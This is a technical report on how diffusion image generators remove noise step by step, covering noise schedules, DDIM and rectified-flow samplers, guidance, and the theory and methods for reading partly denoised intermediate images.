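# Reading the Denoising Steps of Diffusion Image Generators from Their Intermediate Outputs

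## What a diffusion image generator produces at each step

A diffusion image generator is a neural-network system that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. In Stable Diffusion, a well-known example, a user types a description, called a prompt, and the system returns a matching image. Each pass of the network that removes some noise is called a denoising step, and a run can take from a handful of steps to a thousand. The steps produce a series of partly denoised images, which anyone with access to the software can extract and view. Early in a run, even experts can see little in these images because they are mostly noise.

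Researchers have built many tools to get around this. In *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025) screened 1,489 papers from 2020 to early 2025 and kept 81 that tried to explain how diffusion models work. They classed only 14 of these as studies of the denoising dynamics, meaning what happens from step to step. All the tools researchers have built read something the generator computes while making the picture.

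### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It begins with finished pictures and ruins them. Call a training image x0. The forward process mixes it with Gaussian noise ε (random numbers from a bell curve, one for each value in the image):

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

The index t measures how much noise the mixture contains. As t grows, ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image part gets weaker and the noise part gets stronger. The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the image part relative to the noise part.

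A noise schedule sets how fast this happens. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000 noise levels. Each level blends in a small share of new noise, β_t, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1−β) up to that level. With these values, the image keeps about 28% of its original amplitude at t = 500, where the noise is at 96%, and about 0.6% at t = 1000. The image outweighs the noise only when t is below roughly 260. Other models use other schedules, so "step 10" can mean quite different amounts of noise in different papers.

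During training, the program picks an image, a noise level t and some noise ε at random, mixes the noise into the image to make x_t, and gives the network x_t and t. The network outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². The same network handles every noise level. Ho and colleagues also tried having it predict the clean image directly, but got worse pictures in their early experiments. The training objective doesn't reward intermediate images that a person can read, or specify the order in which a horse or a rider should appear.

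### One denoising step

Generation starts from pure noise at the largest t, and t decreases with each step. In this report, step 1 is the first and noisiest step, so step numbers rise as t falls.

A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture. Once the network has supplied a value for ε, the forward equation has only one unknown left, and solving for it gives the clean-image estimate:

x̂0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

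This estimate is available at every step, but it is of little use at the first. The formula divides by √ᾱ_t, which is tiny at the noisy end, so under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, it multiplies any error in the predicted noise at t = 1000 by more than 150. An early estimate is also closer to an average of the pictures still possible than to a prediction of any one of them.

The sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into a run) therefore moves only a short way on each guess and then asks the network again. In the method of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM after the title of their paper, one step is

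x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

where α_t = 1−β_t. The step subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z in an amount set by σ_t. The last step leaves out the fresh noise. Because of z, two runs from the same starting noise end in different pictures.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, rewrote the step around the clean-image estimate:

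x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

Each step takes the current estimate of the picture and adds noise back, slightly less than before, reusing the noise the network just predicted. (Song and colleagues write α_t for what Ho and colleagues call ᾱ_t.) Setting σ_t to zero removes the randomness, and this deterministic version is DDIM. It needs no retraining and can skip most of the thousand noise levels, which is why runs today take 30 or 50 steps. Song and colleagues measured speed-ups of 10 to 50 times over DDPM at high image quality.

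With DDIM, the initial latent uniquely determines the generated image if the prompt and settings stay the same (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). An experimenter can therefore repeat a run exactly, change one thing halfway, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. Song and colleagues found that runs of different lengths from the same starting noise produce images with similar high-level features, so a 30-step run and a 50-step run are at least roughly comparable.

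Many newer generators predict a velocity instead of the noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes rectified-flow models, whose forward process is a straight line from the image x0 to the noise ε, x_t = (1−t)·x0 + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1. The network learns the velocity v = ε − x0, which points from image to noise, and each step of size Δ moves the other way: x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·v. The clean-image estimate becomes x̂0 = x_t − t·v. In the paper's comparison of 61 training formulations, plain rectified flow ranked below ordinary noise prediction, and rectified flow ranked first only when it was trained more heavily on the middle noise levels.

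Velocity prediction is still in use. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) describes a model that outputs a velocity at each step to update x_t, and also predicts a representation of the image that it passes to the next step. Time conventions differ here too. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, defines rectified flow with noise at time 0 and the image at time 1, the reverse of Esser and colleagues' convention.

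### Latents, prompts and guidance

Most image generators denoise a compressed version of an image rather than its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into pixels. They then ran the whole diffusion process on latents. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. They did this to reduce computation, since powerful pixel-based models took hundreds of GPU days to train and used much of that time on detail nobody can perceive.

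The equations above carry over unchanged, with x0 now standing for a latent. Each step is harder to inspect, though, because an observer has to decode the noisy latent first, and the decoder was trained on latents of real pictures, not partly noised ones. Some of the mess in a decoded early step may come from the decoder.

The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the denoising network, each image position produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value. The layer computes

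Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the key vectors. Each position compares its query with every token's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes in that weighted mixture of the values. A position that gives most of its weight to "horse" takes in mostly horse information. Collect the weights for one token over all positions and the result has the layout of the image, one map per token, as *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. These maps are one source of the heat maps that researchers use to follow a run.

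Cross-attention alone often gives pictures that follow the prompt only loosely, and most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the conditioning information (here, the prompt) at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the sampler combines the two predictions:

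ε̃ = (1+w) · ε_θ(x_t, prompt) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

Guidance exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Software usually labels the multiplier 1+w the "guidance scale", and according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), values above 1 improve the match to the prompt but make the pictures less varied. With guidance, each step has three clean-image estimates, based on the prompted prediction, the unprompted prediction and the combination of the two. The sampler follows the combined estimate. A study that displays clean-image estimates needs to specify which it used, because at a high guidance scale the combined estimate can show far more of the prompt than the estimate from the prompted prediction alone.

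The network that makes these predictions is either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. A U-Net reduces the image to progressively coarser grids, down to a bottleneck, and then expands it again, while skip connections carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. Lakhani and colleagues found that the vast majority of interpretability studies examined U-Nets. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and processes them as a sequence. Esser and colleagues use 2 × 2 patches, so a 64 × 64 latent becomes 1,024 patches, and they put the text tokens in the same sequence. Text and image can then influence each other, whereas the older U-Net design uses a fixed encoding of the text. A method that reads a U-Net's cross-attention layers therefore needs adapting before it works on such a transformer. Stable Diffusion switched from a U-Net to a transformer in version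 3.

### What an observer can look at

At any one step, then, five things are available for inspection.

| Quantity | How an observer gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy intermediate, x_t | Copy the latent that the sampler holds and decode it |
| Predicted noise | Take the network's output, or work it out from the velocity |
| Clean-image estimate, x̂0 | Apply the conversion formula, then decode |
| Change since the last step | Subtract one noisy intermediate from the next |
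| Activations | Record the numbers inside the network's layers as it runs, attention weights included |

The first four items in the table overlap more than it suggests. In a deterministic run, anyone who knows x_t, the schedule and the predicted noise can calculate the clean-image estimate and the next change by simple arithmetic. The four items are different views of the same two arrays, though one view can be far easier to interpret by eye than another.

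*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a technique for showing what the model "thinks" the final image will be, by reusing the current noise prediction for all the remaining steps. Under DDIM, the result is exactly the clean-image estimate from the formula above. The image is useful, but describing it as what the model "thinks" claims more than the calculation supports.

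The network computes its output from its activations, which can hold information that the output does not show. Papers often use "latent space" for activations, compressed latents and noisy images, so Lakhani and colleagues give them separate names: X-space for noisy images, Z-space for the latents of latent diffusion models and H-space for activations.

### One prompt over thirty steps

For example, a sampler might be given the prompt "an astronaut riding a horse" and the settings in *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a university course notebook: a 512-pixel image, 30 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The sampler first fills a 64 × 64 latent with random numbers. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then takes 7.5 times the first prediction minus 6.5 times the second, and the timestep t drops by about 33. After step 30, the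 decoder produces the picture.

Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, did almost the same run, with a latent diffusion model, 30 steps of DDIM and the words "on Mars" added to the prompt. They drew saliency maps, which are heat maps of the regions that matter most to the network's output. Early on, the maps highlighted the heads of the horse and the astronaut. The highlighted area then spread, first to the astronaut's body and later to details such as the Martian setting.

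Results from other prompts help estimate the timing. In 50-step DDIM runs, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) shows cross-attention maps that already have the shape of their objects after ten steps, or about step 6 of 30 if both runs space their steps evenly. *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026) shows decoded images for prompts that include a lion with a horse. The images are still mostly noise at steps 5 and 10, although the attention maps already mark out areas for the prompt's concepts, and recognizable structure is visible at steps 25 and 49. If the astronaut run followed similar timing, the horse and rider would have their places by about step 6 but might not be recognizable in the decoded images until around step 15. These numbers are rough because the models and prompts differ.

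The order in which parts of an image appear is not settled. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) gives a timetable: scene layout and main colors in steps 0 to 2, the shape and pose of objects in steps 3 to 6, their identity and material in steps 7 to 10, and fine detail after that. This timetable comes from the instructions for a language model that splits up prompts, so it is a working assumption, not a measurement. It would put the red ground of Mars first, but Mars comes late in the saliency maps of Park and colleagues. Both could be right, since a broad patch of color might settle early without being the region that most affects the network's output. In that case, when Mars appears depends on how "appears" is defined.

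Some parts of a prompt don't refer to objects. "Riding", for example, is a relation between two bodies and has no region of its own. When Park and colleagues asked for "a doctor singing a song", the model produced a man with headphones. They point out that it is hard to tell when and how "singing" became headphones.

The question is when and how each part of the prompt becomes part of the picture, and whether a person can tell by looking. "When" can mean the step at which a person can first see a feature, the step at which some instrument can first detect it in the activations, or the step after which intervening no longer changes it. It cannot mean the step at which the outcome is determined, because in a DDIM run the prompt and the starting noise determine the outcome before step 1.

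At early steps, a generator's activations can contain information about the final image that a viewer cannot see in the decoded image. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the early, noise-dominated stage a "blind spot" in what researchers understand. But *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) reports activations that outline the main object at the second step, when a viewer can make out almost nothing in the decoded image. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) presents a system that answers questions about a run in plain words and can describe the content of the final image from activations at early steps.

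## Why noisy intermediates are hard to read, and what theory says appears first

A viewer sees little at the early steps because the noisy intermediate contains little of the image. The forward equation gives the exact amounts. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ is 0.0034 at t = 750, 0.079 at t = 500 and 0.524 at t = 250. A sampler that spaces its steps evenly reaches those levels a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run.

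If pixel values vary as much as the noise does, ᾱ is also the image's share of the variance of x_t. A quarter of the way through, the image accounts for 0.3% of the variance and the noise for 99.7%. In amplitude, the noise is about 17 times as strong as the image. The image's actual share is usually below 0.3%, because pixels scaled to lie between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, and usually less.

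Other schedules lose the image more slowly. For small pictures, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) found the noisy end of the linear schedule so noisy that skipping up to 20% of the denoising steps barely hurt quality. The paper introduced a cosine schedule instead. The same arithmetic gives these image shares for three common choices:

| Progress through the run | Linear | Cosine | Rectified flow |
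| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 0.3% | about 15% | 10% |
| One half | 8% | about 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 52% | about 85% | 90% |

Watching x_t also gives a misleading impression of how the picture forms. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, tracked deterministic runs of several pretrained models and found that x_t stays close to √ᾱ · (finished image) + √(1−ᾱ) · (starting noise). This formula accounts for 97.5% of the variance along a run in Stable Diffusion and 98.9% in a model of faces. Because it describes a cross-fade, the viewer sees a complete picture emerge from static, as if it had been there from the start. The percentages are high partly because noise makes up most of x_t for much of the run, so they provide little evidence about whether the picture underneath was changing.

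### What the decoder draws from a noisy latent

The decoder in a latent diffusion model is trained only on the latents of real images, so its training doesn't determine what it should output for a latent that is almost all noise.

A decoder can be far more sensitive to some directions in latent space than to others, even when the forward process corrupts them all at the same signal-to-noise ratio (Jeong 2026, *RB-LDC*). Noise along a sensitive direction could appear as a conspicuous patch or texture, while real image content along an insensitive one might not show at all. Jeong inserted a linear layer between the encoder and the diffusion process to protect the sensitive directions, then decoded noisy latents at 15 signal-to-noise ratios. In one configuration, the layer cut the average Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of images differs from real ones,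 by 17.1. It left the decoding of clean latents unchanged, but made FID worse at some middle noise levels. A decoder's performance on clean latents is therefore a poor guide to its performance on noisy ones.

Another remedy is to train the decoder on latents with added noise. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) did this and improved the FID of generated images from 16.14 to 8.38 with one encoder, though reconstruction became slightly less accurate. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) uses the same method to suppress what it calls the decoder's "excessive responses". Both papers address flaws in finished latents, and an early latent is much further from anything an ordinary decoder was trained on. Decoding pure random latents is a simple control, because any colors or textures that appear can't have come from a picture.

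### Why the clean-image estimate starts as a blur

Viewing the clean-image estimate x̂0 removes most of the visible noise, but at early steps the estimate is usually blurry because of the training objective.

The network learns by minimizing the squared error in its predicted noise. Rearranging the forward equation shows that this error equals the error in x̂0 times √ᾱ/√(1−ᾱ), apart from the sign, so at any given noise level the best noise prediction also gives the best clean-image estimate. Now suppose many finished pictures are compatible with x_t, and let m be their average, weighted by probability. For any guess a,

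E‖x0 − a‖² = E‖x0 − m‖² + ‖m − a‖²

where E means the average over the compatible pictures. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess, so the best choice is a = m. The ideal estimate is the average of all the pictures that could have produced x_t. If the possible pictures are a finite list x_1, x_2 and so on, all equally likely beforehand, picture i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ · x_i‖² / (2(1−ᾱ)))

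At the noisiest levels, these weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the average of the whole dataset. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls this ideal the optimal denoiser and distinguishes it from the trained denoiser, which approximates it.

Trained models behave in roughly this way. In *SemanticNVS*, Chen, Wewer and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that generates new camera views of a scene, and saw its clean-image estimates get blurrier as the noise level rose. They imitated these estimates during training by blurring real images, with a stronger blur at higher noise levels.

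The smallest possible example has one pixel, which is either black (−1) or white (1) with equal probability. The average then works out to

x̂0 = tanh(√ᾱ · x_t / (1−ᾱ))

which is a special case of a formula in Ambrogioni (2026), *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*. Early in a run, with ᾱ = 0.1 and x_t = 0.3, the estimate is 0.105. Late in a run, with ᾱ = 0.9 and x_t = 0.9, it differs from 1 by less than one part in ten million.

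On a screen, 0.105 would look like a middle gray, although no finished picture in this example contains gray. The value means that white has a probability of about 55% and black about 45%, so the outcome is almost completely uncertain. In a different dataset, where pixels can be gray, the same 0.105 might be a firm prediction of gray. A reader can't distinguish the two cases from the estimate alone because, as *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) notes, the mean doesn't fully describe the range of plausible images that it averages.

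The same applies to whole pictures. If a horse could equally well face left or right, the ideal estimate is a blur with a faint head at each end. It looks like a painter's rough sketch, but it doesn't depict any one horse. The blur may mean that the horse's direction is still undecided, so an observer who reads it as a plan for the final picture is inferring more than the image shows.

Two features of real systems complicate this. Classifier-free guidance pushes the combined estimate away from any average. Suppose the prompted prediction for the single pixel is 0.3 and the unprompted one is 0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined estimate is 7.5 × 0.3 − 6.5 × 0.1 = 1.6, which is brighter than white, although the prompted prediction still leaves a 35% chance of black. A guided estimate can therefore look settled while the outcome is still uncertain. In latent models, the average is taken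 over latents, not pictures. The average of several real latents need not be the latent of any real picture, and the decoder may turn it into something sharper or stranger than an average of the pictures.

### Coarse structure before fine detail

Blurry intermediate images usually sharpen from large shapes to small ones. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, explains this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and patches of color, and high-frequency waves carry edges and texture.

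In natural images, power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, where α is often close to 2. Dieleman measured 2.45 on a set of photographs and suspects that the smooth surfaces of man-made objects explain the higher figure. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, so the forward process obscures the weak high frequencies first and the strong low ones last. Denoising reverses this order, and each step roughly fills in the next higher band of frequencies, given the lower ones.

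As an example with made-up but plausible numbers, suppose the image's broadest pattern, with one wave across the picture, has 1,000 times the power of the noise before mixing, and the image's power falls as 1/f², where f is the number of waves across the picture. Under the linear schedule, the image then has more power than the noise up to about 2 waves at t = 750, 9 waves at t = 500 and 33 waves at t = 250. Two waves are enough to separate a bright sky from dark ground, but not to show the shape of a horse.

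Dieleman cautions that the relation between noise level and frequency holds on average over many images, and a single image can depart from it. The crossover between signal and noise is gradual, so where to draw the line is arbitrary. The argument also fails for audio waveforms, whose power peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz. It depends on the spectrum of image pixels, and a latent, which is a learned code for an image, need not have the same spectrum.

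Wang and Vastola reach a similar conclusion by a different route, with a derivation that rests on variance instead of frequency. They assume that the training images follow a Gaussian distribution, a single multidimensional bell curve, and then solve the deterministic denoising process exactly. The distribution has a mean picture and a set of independent directions of variation, each with its own variance λ. The clean-image estimate starts near the mean and moves along each direction in an S-shaped curve. A direction has reached about 71% of its final value when

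ᾱ · λ = 1 − ᾱ

that is, when the noise has fallen to the strength of that feature in x_t. Features with large variance pass this point first. On the linear schedule, a feature with λ = 100 passes it near t = 675, one with λ = 1 near t = 259, and one with λ = 0.01 only near t = 27. In a 30-step run those are roughly steps 11, 23 and 30.

Variance is a more general idea than frequency. Wang and Vastola point out that in portraits, head orientation, skin color and gender vary more than glasses or hair texture do, so the theory predicts that those features appear earlier. They call this pattern "outline first, details later", and they found that the solution accurately describes the initial phase of generation in pretrained models. The assumption of a single bell curve becomes less accurate later in a run. A single bell curve has one peak, so every feature in it grows smoothly, and the theory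 cannot describe a choice between a cat and a dog.

In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) changed the noise to test how much of the coarse-to-fine order comes from it and how much a generator needs. In their EqualSNR process, the noise has the same spectrum as the images, so it looks more like clouds than static, and every frequency loses its signal at the same rate. Models trained with this process generated all frequencies together, with no coarse-to-fine order.

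Image quality held up fairly well. To make the comparison fair, Falck and colleagues matched the average signal-to-noise ratio of the two processes at each step, once by adjusting EqualSNR to the standard schedule and once by adjusting the standard process to EqualSNR's. These are the FID scores at 1,000 steps:

| Dataset | Standard schedule | EqualSNR, adjusted to match | Standard, adjusted to match | EqualSNR's own schedule |
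| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (32 pixels) | 17.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| CelebA faces (64 pixels) | 8.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| LSUN churches (128 pixels) | 23.2 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 24.1 |

Falck and colleagues describe the two processes as on par, which is fair overall, although the standard process did clearly better on faces in one of the pairings. EqualSNR was better at fine detail. A simple classifier given only two summary numbers for the highest frequencies could tell images generated by the standard process from real ones 62% to 65% of the time. For EqualSNR images, its accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing.

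Falck and colleagues also tried to reverse the order, generating fine detail before broad structure. Those models failed to train, even with different schedules and as many as 10,000 steps. They take this as partial evidence that fine-to-coarse generation is difficult, but say they can't prove it impossible. Their largest images were 128 pixels wide, far smaller than those current generators produce.

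This test supports the frequency argument as an explanation, because changing the noise changes the order in which outline and details appear, in the way the argument predicts. This means the order reflects the choice of noise and the statistics of pictures, and a generator can work without it. In a standard model the outline appears before the details, but any network that denoised well under the same noise schedule would show much the same order.

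### Sudden commitment

Some features of an image are choices between alternatives, which smooth sharpening doesn't explain. If the animal in the final image could be either a cat or a dog, for example, x_t has to start favoring one over the other at some noise level. Several theories describe this process, and all of them find that it can happen within a narrow part of the run.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyzes the same black-or-white pixel, using a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, as DDPM does. In this analysis, x_t behaves like a ball rolling on a surface that slowly changes shape. Early in the run, the surface is a single valley centered at 0, and the ball rolls back whenever noise pushes it away. When √ᾱ passes √(√2 − 1), or about 0.644, the bottom of the valley rises into a hump and a new valley forms on each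 side. The ball falls into one of them, and the valleys move out toward −1 and 1. This is called symmetry breaking because black and white are interchangeable before the split, while afterward the run is committed to one. The effects of noise added long before the split fade away, and noise added long after it is too weak to push the ball over the hump, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the noise added around the time of the split.

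For one pixel, the split comes at ᾱ ≈ 0.41, or near t = 293 on the linear schedule, when most of the run is over. A whole picture splits much sooner. Imagine a dataset with just one black-and-white picture of d pixels and its exact negative. Setting Ambrogioni's stability condition for two opposite patterns to zero puts the split at

ᾱ = √(d² + 1) − d

which is roughly 1/(2d) for large d. With 100 pixels, ᾱ is only 0.005, and the linear schedule gets there near t = 723. Each pixel holds a sliver of evidence about the same choice, and the slivers add up faster than the noise does. A calculation that knows the two candidate pictures can use this evidence, but a person looking at the static has no such template to compare it with. Commitment can therefore come long before anything is visible.

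DDIM, by contrast, adds no fresh noise. For the single pixel, each step keeps x_t on the same side of zero, so the sign of the starting noise determines the outcome.

Raya and Ambrogioni also tested trained models on five small-image datasets. They started generation late, feeding in pure noise at lower and lower values of t. Quality stayed about the same until t fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply, as their theory predicts. But the test doesn't distinguish their theory well from others. On the linear schedule, x_t at t = 750 is already nearly pure noise, so replacing it with pure noise should do little harm under any theory.

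Their proof for general datasets assumes exact denoising and a finite set of images, centered on zero and all of the same magnitude. A clean, continuous split also requires exact symmetry between the two alternatives, according to *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025); without it, the second resting point appears abruptly. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that an imbalance delays the split and that one outcome continues smoothly from the earlier state. Cats and dogs in a real dataset are not exactly symmetric, so the asymmetric case is the realistic one.

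Biroli and colleagues (2024) analyzed diffusion on high-dimensional data in two bell-shaped clusters, and their theory divides a run into dynamical regimes. As *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) describes it, the run at first favors neither class, then heads toward one of them after a "speciation time" and toward one particular training example after a later "collapse time". *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) equates collapse with memorization, where the model can no longer produce anything new.

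The speciation time is about ½ log d in units where the image's amplitude shrinks as e^(−t). This corresponds to ᾱ ≈ 1/d, the same scaling as for the picture and its negative. A 32 × 32 color picture has 3,072 values, so speciation would occur near ᾱ = 0.0003, about a tenth of the way through a run on the linear schedule. This order-of-magnitude estimate assumes that the two classes' average pictures differ substantially across all the pixels. Classes that differ less would separate later.

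Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measure this in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* by tracking the class-conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the class once x_t is known. The run settles on a class where this entropy changes fastest. For two bell-shaped clusters, the entropy depends on a single ratio, the squared distance between the cluster centers in x_t divided by the variance around them. The classes overlap almost completely when the ratio is far below 1, and the class is nearly certain when it is far above 1, so the entropy changes appreciably only in between. Handke and colleagues estimated the entropy in two trained generators, one of them Stable Diffusion 1.5, and report that it consistently identifies the noise levels at which class-specific features form.

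They also found that how sudden the change looks depends on the noise process. As d grows, the transition gets sharper relative to the length of the run in the usual process, but not in one that leaves the image at full strength and keeps adding noise. Handke and colleagues say the practical significance of this is unclear. Rescaling x_t turns one process into the other, however, so the sharpening comes from how time is counted. For a real sampler, the useful measure is the number of steps over which the signal-to-noise ratio changes appreciably. Around t = 750 on the linear schedule, a tenfold change takes about 150 noise levels, or four to five steps of a 30-step run, so a "sudden" transition need not happen in a single step.

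Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved bounds on when such commitments happen. In their setup, one adds noise to an image of a brown cat and then denoises it. With little noise the result is still a brown cat, and with a lot of noise it can be anything. In between there may be a range of noise levels, the critical window, in which the result is a cat of any color. The window opens at the noise level where brown cats become indistinguishable from cats in general, and closes where some cats start to overlap with things that aren't cats.

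In their time units, the lower end of the window grows with the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper end with the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and everything else. Ignoring constants, distances of 10 and 100 put the lower end at ᾱ = 0.01 and the upper end at ᾱ = 0.0001. During generation, "cat" is then settled at about ᾱ = 0.0001, and the color only after ᾱ passes 0.01. If the cats differ from one another more than they differ from dogs, the bounds don't guarantee a window. For data that form a tree of groups within groups, Li and Chen prove that the result matches successively narrower groups at a series of noise levels, for example animal, then cat, then brown cat.

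The theorem assumes that the data are a mixture of groups, each with a single peak and tails that fall off at least as fast as a bell curve's. It also assumes perfect denoising in continuous time. Li and Chen describe their predictions as rigorous but less precise than the non-rigorous ones of Biroli and colleagues. The follow-up *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) drops the assumptions about the shape of the data and extends the result to models that generate text one token at a time.

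### From ideal denoisers to trained networks

Most of these theories describe an ideal denoiser. A network that minimized its training error perfectly on a finite set of images would, late in every run, predict one of those images exactly, so it would only produce copies. Generators that make new pictures must therefore differ from the ideal, and a theory of the ideal denoiser doesn't show where they differ from it.

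Part of the departure comes from the network's design. Ambrogioni considers networks in which each output pixel depends only on a neighborhood of the input, with the same rule applied everywhere. Such a network generally can't make x_t unstable in the direction of one particular full-size picture. The first patterns to become unstable are broad, smooth waves across the image, which connects symmetry breaking to the frequency argument. In a large model trained on ImageNet, Ambrogioni found that, as predicted, the resistance to broad patterns weakened and distant parts of the image became correlated at about the same noise level. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, near the moment of commitment, the neighborhood needed to denoise one spot grows until it is comparable in size to the entire image.

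Measuring the transition in real data also requires simplifying the data. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* tested its theory on pairs of clothing types, such as trousers and sneakers, after reducing each picture to its 30 main directions of variation. The paper notes that the splits it computes may not match those of the full images.

Much of this theory concerns generation without a prompt, where the image could still become a cat or a dog. The prompt "an astronaut riding a horse" rules out a cow before step 1 but leaves open the pose, the layout and the direction the horse faces. The theories could apply to those choices too, but applying them would require knowing how pictures that match the prompt fall into groups, and nobody has a list of those groups.

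Finally, the theories concern x_t and the ideal output for it. Two networks with the same outputs would have the same commitment times, even if only one had a distinct internal signal for "horse". Telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

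## What can be seen by inspecting the intermediate images directly

The simplest way to study a run is to print its images in order and describe what appears. Ho and colleagues did this in 2020 with a model that generates 32×32-pixel images without a prompt. They printed the model's estimate of the clean image repeatedly throughout the run, and called this progressive generation. Large features appeared in the estimates first and details appeared last.

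The display grew out of an argument about data compression. A sender transmits a picture as a series of less and less noisy versions, and at any point the receiver can estimate the picture by applying the formula for x̂0 to the latest version. Ho and colleagues measured the error of that estimate on test images. It fell steeply over the first few bits, and after 1.78 bits per pixel value it was down to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see. Recovering the picture exactly would take another 1.97 bits, so more than half of the information describes differences that nobody can perceive. This measures only pixel error, so the claim that large features come first is based on looking at the pictures.

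Ho and colleagues also saved x_t at several noise levels in a model of celebrity faces, then finished the run several times from each saved point with different noise. The finished faces differed only in fine detail when the saved point was late in the run, and shared only large-scale features when it was early. Comparing them shows which features x_t had already determined and which could still change, which a single series of estimates can't show.

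### Three displays of the same run

The more common display is the decoded noisy intermediate. *Probing Latent Diffusion* (Lemke and KC, 2022), a student project on Stable Diffusion, calls this traditional visualization frustrating. In a run of 100 steps, the first 20 or so look like noise, and then an image appears "rapidly and without warning". Although the display hides nearly everything early in a run, it shows exactly what the sampler holds, so it is the right one for determining when a viewer could first recognize something.

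The clean-image estimate shows layout and color sooner than the noisy image the sampler is updating, but its blur hides how uncertain the prediction is. The estimate also looks more finished than the noisy image.

A third option is to subtract each noisy intermediate from the next, in the hope of isolating what one step contributed. What this shows depends on the sampler. In a deterministic DDIM run, the formulas for x_t and for the update combine to

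x_{t−1} − x_t = (√ᾱ_{t−1} − √ᾱ_t) · x̂0 − (√(1−ᾱ_t) − √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

where t−1 stands for the next noise level that the sampler visits. On the linear schedule, the first of 30 steps adds about 0.0025 of the clean-image estimate and removes about 0.00002 of the predicted noise. The difference is therefore a very faint copy of x̂0, blur included. On an ordinary screen it amounts to less than one gray level, so an observer has to brighten it several hundred times to see anything. At the last step the proportions reverse. The predicted noise outweighs the estimate by about 17 to 1, and the difference looks like static.

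The difference between consecutive images also depends on the sampler. DDPM adds fresh noise, which at the first step of a thousand-step run is more than ten times as strong as everything else in the difference. In a rectified-flow model, the difference contains the estimated clean image and the predicted noise in equal proportions at every step, so it stays noisy throughout. With latent models, the result also depends on whether one subtracts the latents or the decoded images.

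Lemke and KC instead compared two predictions at the same step. They subtracted the noise predicted without the prompt from the noise predicted with it, and mapped the size of the difference at each of the 64 × 64 positions in the latent. In a run for "pyramids in Kansas", they could see pyramid shapes in the map at step 5, about 20 steps before they could see them in the decoded images. For a marble Eiffel Tower on a desk, the map showed the outline after the first step. By step 15 it also showed the tower's decks and arches, while the decoded image was still uninterpretable.

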